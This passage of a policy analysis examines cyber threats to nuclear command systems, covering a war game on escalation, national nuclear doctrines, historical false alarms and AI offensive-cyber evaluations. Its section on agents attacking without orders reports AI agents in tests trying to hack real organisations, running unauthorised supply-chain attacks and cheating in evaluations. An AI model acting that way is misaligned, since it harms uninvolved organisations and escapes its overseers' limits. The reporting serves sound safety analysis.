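New equipment can also bring new weaknesses. Breaking Defense warns that connecting a normally closed nuclear system to networks resembling the internet carries risks as well as benefits. Hays points out that the older warning satellites went through strict certification for nuclear use, but some newer networks may contribute data without it. Officers would then have more sensors but less assurance about each one. Hays asks how much weight they should give this data when a president may have only minutes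 to decide, and the Pentagon needs an answer before a crisis.

The most dangerous way to protect the systems is to let more people launch nuclear weapons. Suppose each commander with predelegated authority has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis. With 20 such commanders, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. Schneider warns that fear of cyberattacks could push states to put forces on alert and delegate launch authority, and that even minor interference could then cause an accident.

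### Protection alongside a ban

Protection and a ban can support each other. Strong backups give a government less reason to break its promise, because an attack would probably fail. This matters because NTI expects that verifying such a promise may be very difficult or even impossible. Backups also reduce the danger when a state catches its rival cheating. If a ban had made harmless intrusions rare, discovering one would be more frightening, but a president whose other links still worked could protest before deciding whether to prepare for war.

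A ban could still help defenders. If most governments obeyed it, security teams would face fewer skilled intruders, and military planners would have less reason to adopt risky protections such as predelegation. A ban could also cover physical attacks on radars and command posts, which secure software cannot stop.

Protecting nuclear systems can mean sharing equipment with other systems, which makes a ban harder to write. A state can make its warning network harder to blind by using data from ordinary military and commercial satellites. But if nuclear systems are separate, the parties to a ban can more easily specify what it covers. NTI wants more separation but accepts that complete separation would be expensive. A country that spreads its nuclear messages across hundreds of ordinary satellites may gain a sturdier network, but its rivals are unlikely to promise not to attack any of those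 satellites in a conventional war.

A ban and efforts to protect the systems also conflict over secrecy and spying. A ban might require a country to identify its protected systems, but its security officials would rather not give an enemy a list of targets. Those officials may also want to enter a rival's networks to learn what tools its hackers are preparing. A ban on intrusions would forbid this if the networks were part of the rival's nuclear command system, even if the purpose was defensive.

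A government can start protecting its systems before it settles these conflicts. It can add a different kind of radio link, train crews to work without computers and search its networks for intruders while diplomats argue over the wording of a ban. If the talks fail, it will still have the extra link and the trained crews.

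## Whether states under such attack would escalate

Each of the four views depends on a guess about how leaders would react if someone attacked their nuclear command system. Nobody has seen a government discover, in the middle of a war, that a nuclear-armed enemy was shutting that system down. So the evidence comes from a large war game, what governments say they would do, and accidents and conventional strikes that affected nuclear forces.

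### A war game with 115 cabinets

Between 2018 and 2020, Schneider and colleagues ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country called Our State, with a head of state, a defence minister and other advisers. Its rival, Other State, was equally strong, and both countries had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

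In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. It says it will protect its territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario they played, the teams wrote a plan and ticked the actions they wanted from a list of sixteen, ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Fewer teams played the second scenario because some sessions used only the first.

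The researchers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of cyber strengths and weaknesses. Each team learned from one handout whether it had a cyber weapon that could attack Other State's nuclear command system, and from another whether Other State had such a weapon against Our State. The handouts described the two weapons in nearly identical words. Each would probably succeed, and it would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

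If use-them-or-lose-them pressure is strong, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons, especially those with no cyber weapon of their own. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite:

| | Cyber weapon and vulnerable | Cyber weapon only | Vulnerable only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in scenario 1 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| Put nuclear forces on alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
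| Used nuclear weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams in scenario 2 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Attacked the rival's command system | 92% | 82% | Just over 30% of these two groups combined | (see left) |
| Used nuclear weapons | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The rate was almost 90% among teams with the cyber weapon, and the teams that were only vulnerable had the lowest rate of the four groups.

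The percentages imply that about eight teams used nuclear weapons, five that had only the cyber weapon and three that had it but were also vulnerable. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the 50 teams that had it is about 0.4%, so that result is unlikely to be luck. The gap between five and three is much weaker evidence that vulnerability made a difference, because a split at least that lopsided towards the weapon-only group would happen by chance about three times in ten.

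There are no comparable rates for predelegation and automation because neither was among the sixteen actions on the form. They appear only where a team wrote them in. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams adopted them to make up for their vulnerability. In one of several plans they quote, the team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell Other State about it.

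The counts of counterforce plans cover all the teams and are not broken down by condition. In the second scenario, 43 teams described an effort to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty would have used a cyberattack on its command system, and nineteen would have combined that cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes. The other four planned physical attacks without the cyberattack, and none of them had received the cyber weapon.

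### Why vulnerable teams held back

Many vulnerable players said the threat to their command system made them more careful with nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% said so in the first scenario and 48% in the second. Some explained that they doubted their own weapons would work, and one wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

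This fits the strike-first condition described earlier. Teams that doubted their own weapons had more to lose by striking first, while teams that had the cyber weapon saw an attack as safer. One of these cyber-armed teams planned to attack Other State's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, and then demand its surrender.

The players were also more confident in the cyber weapon than the handouts justified. The handouts described both countries' weapons in the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. Just over 30% of the teams that had no cyber weapon in the second scenario included one in their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested it would work. Many players considered a cyberattack on nuclear command less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

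Fear still pushed vulnerable teams to escalate early, but they turned to the cyber weapon before the nuclear one. Of the vulnerable teams that had the cyber weapon, 92% used it in the second scenario, and many said they felt pressed to do so because of their own weakness. One team assumed that Other State had already compromised its system and wanted to attack first to buy time.

If two real governments behaved like these teams, each would attack the other's command system soon after a war began. The game ended before any team had to respond to such an attack.

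### What the game could not test

The most important limit is that nobody attacked the players' command system. The players only read an intelligence report saying that Other State could attack it. A cabinet that hears about a weakness has time to discuss it, but one whose screens have just gone blank may not. The result is evidence against the claim that knowing about a vulnerability makes leaders fire first, but much weaker evidence about what they would do once an attack had started.

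The cyber weapon in the game also only stopped launches. It did not blind warning satellites or create false missile tracks. A player who thinks his missiles won't launch has a reason to hold back, but one who sees 200 incoming missiles may have a reason to fire.

Some vulnerable teams may not have taken the threat seriously. The handout said it was unclear how to fix the weakness, but many teams planned to fix it anyway. They may have shown restraint partly because they believed they would soon be safe.

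The samples are also small. None of the 23 teams that had the vulnerability but not the weapon used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 12% (at 95% confidence), which would be an appalling risk of nuclear war in a crisis. The teams with neither the weapon nor the vulnerability didn't use nuclear weapons either, so the vulnerable teams couldn't have had a lower rate. The claim that vulnerability made players more cautious about nuclear use therefore rests on their alert decisions and what they wrote.

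About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Only 16% claimed nuclear expertise and 15% cyber expertise. The players included naval officers, diplomats, graduate students, Silicon Valley engineers and, in the online version, a former head of state. Both laypeople and nuclear and cyber experts used the cyber weapon, so willingness to use it does not seem to come only from inexperience.

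The players spent about three hours on the game, and no lives depended on their choices. This could bias the results in either direction. Players might use nuclear weapons more freely because the deaths are imaginary, or less freely because they never feel the panic of a real attack. Schneider and colleagues argue that the format at least held people's attention, because 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey.

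The teams also made decisions as groups, which sometimes stopped their most aggressive member. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal", but a cabinet could not overrule an American president in this way.

The game provides the least evidence about weak states. Its two sides, Our State and Other State, were equals, each with submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. If North Korea's command system were attacked, its leaders would have far fewer weapons and face a much stronger enemy. More than a third of the players in each scenario said they would have done more in cyberspace if the two sides had been unequal, whichever side was stronger, but they did not play out such a crisis.

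Later games could fill some of these gaps. The Hoover Institution at Stanford publishes the scripts, handouts and surveys, so other researchers could run the game again with serving officials or with a scenario in which the attack happens. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* gives players two moves instead of one, and varies the structure of the warning network and the vulnerability of the nuclear weapons themselves.

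Given these limits, the restraint of vulnerable players could easily disappear under a real attack. Their overconfidence in a cyber weapon is more likely to carry over, because real leaders would also decide whether to use such a weapon before anything had gone wrong and after being told it would probably work. But a real briefing might describe the chances of failure more accurately than the handout did. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weapon stronger than any a state is likely to have against a command system with good backups.

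### What governments say they would do

Russia, the United States and North Korea have all published statements that treat cyberattacks on nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use. Players who thought such an attack was a mild option judged it differently from these governments.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is enemy action against critically important state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Nuclear command systems seem to fit this description as well as any infrastructure does, though the document does not use the term "command system". The condition covers any kind of action, so a cyberattack or drone strike would count as much as a bombing.

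Russia's 2020 principles already had a very similar condition, and the 2024 revision mainly loosened other parts of the policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", whereas the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity. The new version also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Harvard's Belfer Center calls this a key innovation and links it to President Vladimir Putin's wish to discourage Western help for Ukraine.

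An attacker who plants convincing false data could make it appear that either of two other Russian conditions for considering nuclear use has been met, even with no real weapon in the air. One condition is receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. The other is receiving such data that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has crossed Russia's border.

American policy has changed more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks, such as those on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". This is the clearest statement on the subject by any of the major nuclear powers. The 2010 review also referred to extreme circumstances,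 but NTI points out that the two reviews differ dramatically in what counts as extreme.

The Biden administration dropped the list. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The department's summary of the policy, *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, likewise refers to high-consequence attacks by non-nuclear means without naming a target. An attack that disabled U.S. missile warning would presumably qualify, but a rival would have to infer that.

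The 2018 wording now seems closer to current policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". His remark did not formally readopt the 2018 text.

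The Pentagon is carrying out a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby's office and Strategic Command are running it. In August, Colby said that officials were also reviewing the guidance for using nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he announced no policy change and said the review would stay secret. Rivals may therefore not learn whether the United States has changed its plans for responding to an attack on its command system.

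The most alarming threat comes from North Korea, whose 2022 law says that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control of its nuclear weapons, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that the strike would follow a plan decided in advance, and interprets the clause as a warning against trying to kill the country's leader, Kim Jong Un.

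The analyst Ankit Panda thinks "automatically" may mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed, according to *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a Reuters analysis reprinted in the Business Standard. That would be a form of predelegation, with a person rather than a machine making the decision. A cyberattack that only cut Kim off from his forces might trigger it.

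The law also allows nuclear use before an attack arrives. Its conditions include an attack on the nuclear command body that "has been carried out or is imminent", according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. If North Korean officials found hidden software in their launch network, they could decide that an attack was imminent even though nothing had stopped working.

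China, by contrast, has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack or a conventional strike on its command system, however serious. But the Pentagon has judged in its annual reports on China's military that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of the country's nuclear forces or their command and control.

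A false warning could lead China to unintentionally break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese leaders who believed American nuclear missiles were in the air would think they were responding to a first strike.

| Policy | Does it cover non-nuclear attacks on command systems? | Stated response |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | Yes, by describing infrastructure that a nuclear response depends on | Nuclear use becomes possible |
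| United States, 2018 | Yes, by name | The president could consider nuclear use |
| United States, 2022 | Not by name | Nuclear weapons deter a narrow range of very serious attacks |
| North Korea, 2022 | Yes, by name | Automatic and immediate nuclear strike |
| China | No | No first use of nuclear weapons |

These statements are weak evidence of what leaders would do. A government publishes a nuclear threat to discourage an attack, so it has a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than it is. North Korea has the strongest reason to exaggerate, because its command system is probably the easiest to destroy. One of the principles listed in the Russian document is to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

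A threat can still shape later decisions. Officials write war plans and train commanders to fit the published policy, and a leader who has promised an automatic response may fear looking weak if none comes. An attacker would also be reckless to assume that three governments are all bluffing. The American and Russian texts leave the choice to a president, so they support only the modest conclusion that an attack on a command system would lead leaders to consider nuclear use when they otherwise might not have.

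### When the warning was false

Real accidents show how officers have reacted to bad data. On 9 November 1979, the training tape described earlier made American screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

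The faulty chip in June 1980 made the number of incoming missiles on the screens change erratically, and bomber crews started their engines. Again the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers looked more like a malfunction than an attack.

The Soviet alarm came at a worse time, on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner. The Oko warning satellites indicated one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed any, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

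These alarms are the closest real equivalent to an attack that plants false data. They show that people do not automatically believe their screens, even in a tense year. But officers disbelieved the alarms because the apparent attack was too small or too erratic, or because it did not match another sensor's data. A skilled attacker faking a missile strike would try to avoid these flaws.

The officers also had no reason to suspect sabotage. Petrov could treat a strange reading as a fault because faults were common in a new system. If he had known that American hackers were inside the network, he might have trusted the reading less. But he might also have suspected that the Americans were interfering with missile warning because they were about to attack.

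The false alarms could also frighten the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the 1979 incident and wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain. Nothing worse followed, but American forces had started preparing for nuclear war because of a simulated attack on a tape. If the Soviet government had seen those preparations before learning of the error, it might have concluded that the United States was about to attack.

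### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, for most of an hour. The cause was an improperly installed circuit card in an underground computer. Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that the crews could not rule out that a hacker had cut the links or was trying to launch the missiles.

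For that hour, the crews saw much the same symptoms as a disruptive attack would cause. Fear of losing its other weapons did not lead the United States to prepare to use them. Officials said the president could still have responded to an attack, and about 400 other land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected.

This incident supports the case for backups, but it is weaker evidence of how a victim of an attack would behave. It happened on a Saturday with no crisis under way, so a fault was by far the most likely explanation. The same failure during a war over Taiwan would look much more like an attack, especially if American radars or satellites failed in the same hour. A country with only 50 missiles would also have lost contact with all of them.

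### Strikes on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has since deliberately attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024, its drones damaged an early-warning radar site at Armavir in southern Russia and, days later, targeted another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. American officials told Ukraine they were worried Russia might think someone was trying to weaken its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

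Russia's 2020 principles were in force at the time. Russia could have argued that the strikes met the principles' condition on attacks against infrastructure needed for a nuclear response, but it did not use nuclear weapons. The condition evidently allows Russian leaders to consider nuclear use without committing them to it.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked aircraft at several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, using 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries nearby. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Many of these aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, although Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

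By then the 2024 principles applied, including the rule on joint attacks by non-nuclear states and their nuclear-armed supporters. Russia answered with large missile and drone attacks on Ukraine, but again did not use nuclear weapons.

The strikes are good evidence against any simple rule that damage to nuclear forces leads to nuclear use. Russia was fighting a major war, the damage was deliberate and visible, and Russia could have cited its published policy to justify a nuclear response. But the strikes put little pressure on Russia to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect it to follow with a nuclear attack. Russia also kept its submarines, its land-based missiles, most of its radars and its ability to send orders.

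If American missiles had hit the same radars, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether the United States was blinding them before a first strike. Russia's restraint toward Ukraine doesn't show what they would have concluded.

India's strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025 is a closer case because both countries had nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then said none had taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, though the announcement may have been a nuclear signal. There is no public evidence that the strike disabled any part of Pakistan's command system.

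### How much the absence of nuclear use can prove

None of these seven incidents led to nuclear use. This rules out the strongest version of the argument for a ban, that a state will almost always fire if it loses part of its command system or receives a false warning. Officers checked what had happened and leaders waited, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons even after its nuclear forces suffered real damage during a war.

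But seven peaceful outcomes are too few to establish that the risk is small. If each incident had carried the same independent chance of nuclear use, a run of seven without any would still be compatible with a chance as high as 35%, again at 95% confidence. The real risk in most of them, including the Wyoming outage, was surely far lower, but showing that requires looking at what people did in each case and how close they came to a launch order.

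Governments have probably hidden other outages, false alarms and intrusions. None of these can have led to nuclear use either, because the world would have noticed. The true record of restraint is therefore longer than the public one, though some hidden cases may have come closer to disaster than any made public.

A bigger difficulty is that the incidents differ too much from the case that worries supporters of a ban, in which a state already at war with a nuclear-armed enemy finds its command system failing for reasons its operators can't identify. The false alarms and the 2010 outage involved no attacker. Ukraine attacked but had no nuclear weapons. India had them, but no public evidence shows that it tried to cut Pakistan's leaders off from their arsenal. Studying more peacetime accidents would reveal little about how a state would act under those wartime conditions.

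In both the war game and the real incidents, people with other weapons in reserve and time to think usually found a reason to wait. A ban would matter most where an attack could take away both the reserve and the time, which is when the target has a small arsenal or centralised command posts, or is already at war. The game also suggests that leaders may persuade themselves to launch such an attack because they trust a cyber weapon too much. A general ban would address that danger directly if states obeyed it, but the narrow ban would not.

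## Whether AI can reach nuclear command systems

The organisers of the war game gave some teams a cyber weapon and told them it would probably work. A real government would first have to get into its rival's network and stay there unnoticed. AI models can now take over simulated company networks without human help, but a launch network is a much harder target. An AI agent might also attack a network without orders, and the chance of that depends on how the agent tends to behave as well as its skill.

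### What AI can do to ordinary networks

The most detailed public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

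Another range, Cooling Tower, centres on the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the following month that a newer version got through.

Neither range had anyone defending it, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers split the network into three parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, installed automated protection and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity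 simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Defences | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with nobody responding | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, with nobody responding | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, with nobody responding | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with nobody responding | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
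| Zero Energy | Strong, with nobody responding | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with nobody responding | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In Zero Energy, the agents had to take control of the research systems without being told how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

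The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. No security team was watching, and the network had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines. A setup mistake also let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep off limits, although the agents still had no passwords. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in.

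AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own.

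OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability in September 2026, under its own system for rating dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Neither condition requires success every time. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested Astra on 226 challenges that used real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

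Known attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive. After a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the government has not identified the tools. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That is worrying for an organisation with unpatched computers on the internet, but the core of a nuclear command system should have no such computers.

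### Why a launch network is a harder target

Nuclear command networks are normally closed, whereas an attacker can reach most companies through the internet from anywhere in the world. Even an AI model that is very good at exploiting software has to enter a closed network through a person, a piece of equipment or another network that connects to it.

The equipment inside may also be old or unusual. Until 2019, one US network for nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. AI models can learn about Windows, which the target computers in Zero Energy ran, from an enormous amount of public writing, but very little is public about the software in a launch control centre. Mishra and Reiner add that nuclear planners have historically preferred predictable software that people can verify, which should make tampering easier to notice.

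Old equipment loses much of this protection once it connects to newer networks, as Hays warned. It may also be impossible to patch or monitor, and the NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline if they can be reached from the internet.

Human procedures are a further barrier. Crews check launch orders against sealed codes, so a hacker who puts a false order on a screen still has to get past that check. If a hacker blocks a real order, officers will try another radio, send an aircraft or pass the message by hand.

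Lindsay wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of gaining remote access to a nuclear command system and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated". Even after learning how the system works, attackers would have to build tools for that one target and rehearse the operation until their commanders trusted it. They would then need a hidden channel to receive reports from their software and update it, as well as separate intelligence on whether the victim had noticed. Lindsay considers this difficult even for the NSA and the CIA. He expects any attacker to want other forces to fall back on if the operation failed, so the most likely attackers are other nuclear powers.

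Staying hidden for long is hard because an intruder has to avoid detection every day. If defenders had a 20% chance of finding an intruder on any given day, the intruder would still have about an 87% chance of staying hidden for the 15 hours or so of a typical Zero Energy run. But even if the defenders' chance were only 1% a day, the intruder would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Access that survives until a war may then stop working, because the victim switches to reserve equipment and procedures, and the fighting damages the networks that the attackers had studied.

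AI has probably made some of Lindsay's steps easier. The Astra models built their own tools for unfamiliar problems, and a model can search stolen documents or code much faster than a person can. But a model cannot rehearse an attack on secret equipment without a good copy of it. It also cannot experiment on a launch network as freely as an agent could in Zero Energy, where the agent could fail repeatedly without anyone investigating. One failed experiment on a launch network might expose the whole operation. Lindsay thinks monitoring and counterintelligence can give defenders the advantage when a target is this complex and valuable.

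### The connections that remain

No command system can be completely isolated, because it has to receive warnings, send orders and get repairs. Suppliers are one source of exposure, so military planners have to worry about every company that designs, tests or makes a part. Tampering at the factory could introduce a flaw before the part is installed.

The Zero Energy result also matters most for those suppliers. Many do sensitive technical work on ordinary office networks, much like the one AISI simulated. An AI agent that could never reach a launch network might still steal a supplier's designs and give human attackers some of the knowledge Lindsay says they need.

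Attackers could also get in through maintenance, because technicians bring in updates, spare parts and test equipment. Stuxnet reached computers at an Iranian enrichment plant even though they were not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet targeted only nuclear fuel production, and Lindsay expects a working nuclear force to be a harder target.

Satellites have to communicate by radio with stations on the ground, so a military can't isolate the whole system. Many also serve conventional forces, so more people and computers connect to them. Warning centres are similarly exposed when they take in outside data, as NORAD does with Pathfinder. Someone who corrupted one of Pathfinder's commercial sources could mislead officers without entering the nuclear system, though the other sensors might reveal the error.

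Hackers have reportedly disabled one military warning network. Lindsay cites reports that Israel used cyber operations against Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. The account is unconfirmed, and air defences are not a nuclear command system, but the example is more relevant than an attack on a company. In 2013 the head of US Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and control and on the weapons themselves.

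These openings are more dangerous for some states than for others. Lindsay worries most about a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a much stronger opponent, as North Korea faces the United States. He rates the risk for the United States, Russia and China as moderate because each has capable defences or enough weapons to retaliate, but also faces a skilled rival.

More attackers may soon be able to attack the outer connections. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. A developer can cut off a dangerous user's access to a hosted model, but not to a copy on the user's own computers. Lindsay thought groups without state backing were unlikely to have much ability to attack nuclear command. That still seems right for the core of the system, but it is less reassuring for a supplier's office network.

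### Agents that attack without orders

During tests in July 2026, some AI agents tried to compromise real people and organisations when they were only supposed to attack a simulation. AISI, which was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models, found 19 such attempts across 122 runs, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. A second tester reported incidents at the same time, and some of the attempts the two testers disclosed succeeded.

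AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other organisations rely on. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had already found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

None of these accounts mentions a nuclear command system. The 19 actions can't be converted into a rate, because one run could include several. The testers had also told the agents to hack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would start an attack. They are much better evidence about the spying agent imagined earlier, which has orders to enter one network and finds a way into another. The September result is especially worrying because a more skilled model stayed within its limits less often than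 its predecessors.

An agent that left its test environment would still have to cross the same gap between the internet and a launch network. An accident is more plausible if people put the agent inside a military network themselves. An intelligence service might spend years getting into a rival's network, which is the hardest part, and then use an agent there to sort through the data. The agent could then reach the launch network by following a connection that the service's officers had not noticed.

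Such an accident would also require far less than the secret control that Lindsay describes, because the agent would not need to rehearse, stay hidden or block a launch at the right moment. It could disable a monitoring program for ten minutes, achieve nothing useful and get caught. Lindsay's assessment is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government could reliably disable a rival's nuclear forces, but a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility of an attack that no one ordered.

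### When leaders believe someone has got in

There is no public evidence that an AI system has entered any country's nuclear command system. Public tests support only the narrower claim that the newest models can take over some well-defended networks if they already have a foothold and nobody is responding to the attack. An enemy still looks unlikely to gain lasting, hidden control of the command system of a large nuclear power with isolated networks and alert defenders.

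Leaders might fear an AI intrusion even if nobody has touched their network. In an earlier example, a government put the chance of hidden software in its network at 20%, and a search that found nothing lowered this to about 7%. Suppose that news of AI hacking raised the starting estimate to 40%, and officials thought the search would miss an AI-built intruder half the time. A search that found nothing would then lower their estimate only to 25%, which is still higher than the first government's estimate before its search.

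A potential attacker can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how well its cyberattack has worked. Lindsay lists this as one of the routes to war, because the attacker may then strike, believing that the victim can't fully retaliate. Players in the war game were already too confident in a weapon they knew only from a handout. A president who hears that an AI model succeeded in every completed run may also be too confident in it, without asking whether anyone was defending the network.

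Others could exploit these fears without reaching a command system. Lindsay describes an outsider who uses false signs to persuade one nuclear power that another is about to attack. He also warns that rumours on social media and unrelated hacking could add to the confusion in a crisis. Better AI makes reports of a break-in more believable, because a government can no longer dismiss a break-in as beyond anyone's ability.

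The states most exposed to attacks are also likely to have the most trouble establishing that a suspected attack did not happen. A country with a small arsenal and few cyber specialists may be unable to search its networks thoroughly in peacetime, let alone in the hours after a warning screen has failed.

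## Whether the attacked state could tell what it was facing

A government that finds an intruder has to work out whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, whether the target is nuclear or conventional, who is responsible, and whether anyone ordered the intrusion. If officials had an 80% chance of being right about each of these four questions, independently of the others, they would get all four right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

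### Spying looks like preparation for an attack

States break into networks to prepare wartime attacks, but also to defend themselves by watching a rival's hackers. Both kinds of intrusion look much the same to the network's owner. The cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that victims are therefore unlikely to see a defensive intrusion as defensive. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), he said it is easier to tell offence from defence when a rival builds bombers and tanks, whereas the victim of an intrusion may "assume the worst".

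Spying can require as much access as a simple attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino group needed no more access than spying for defensive purposes requires.

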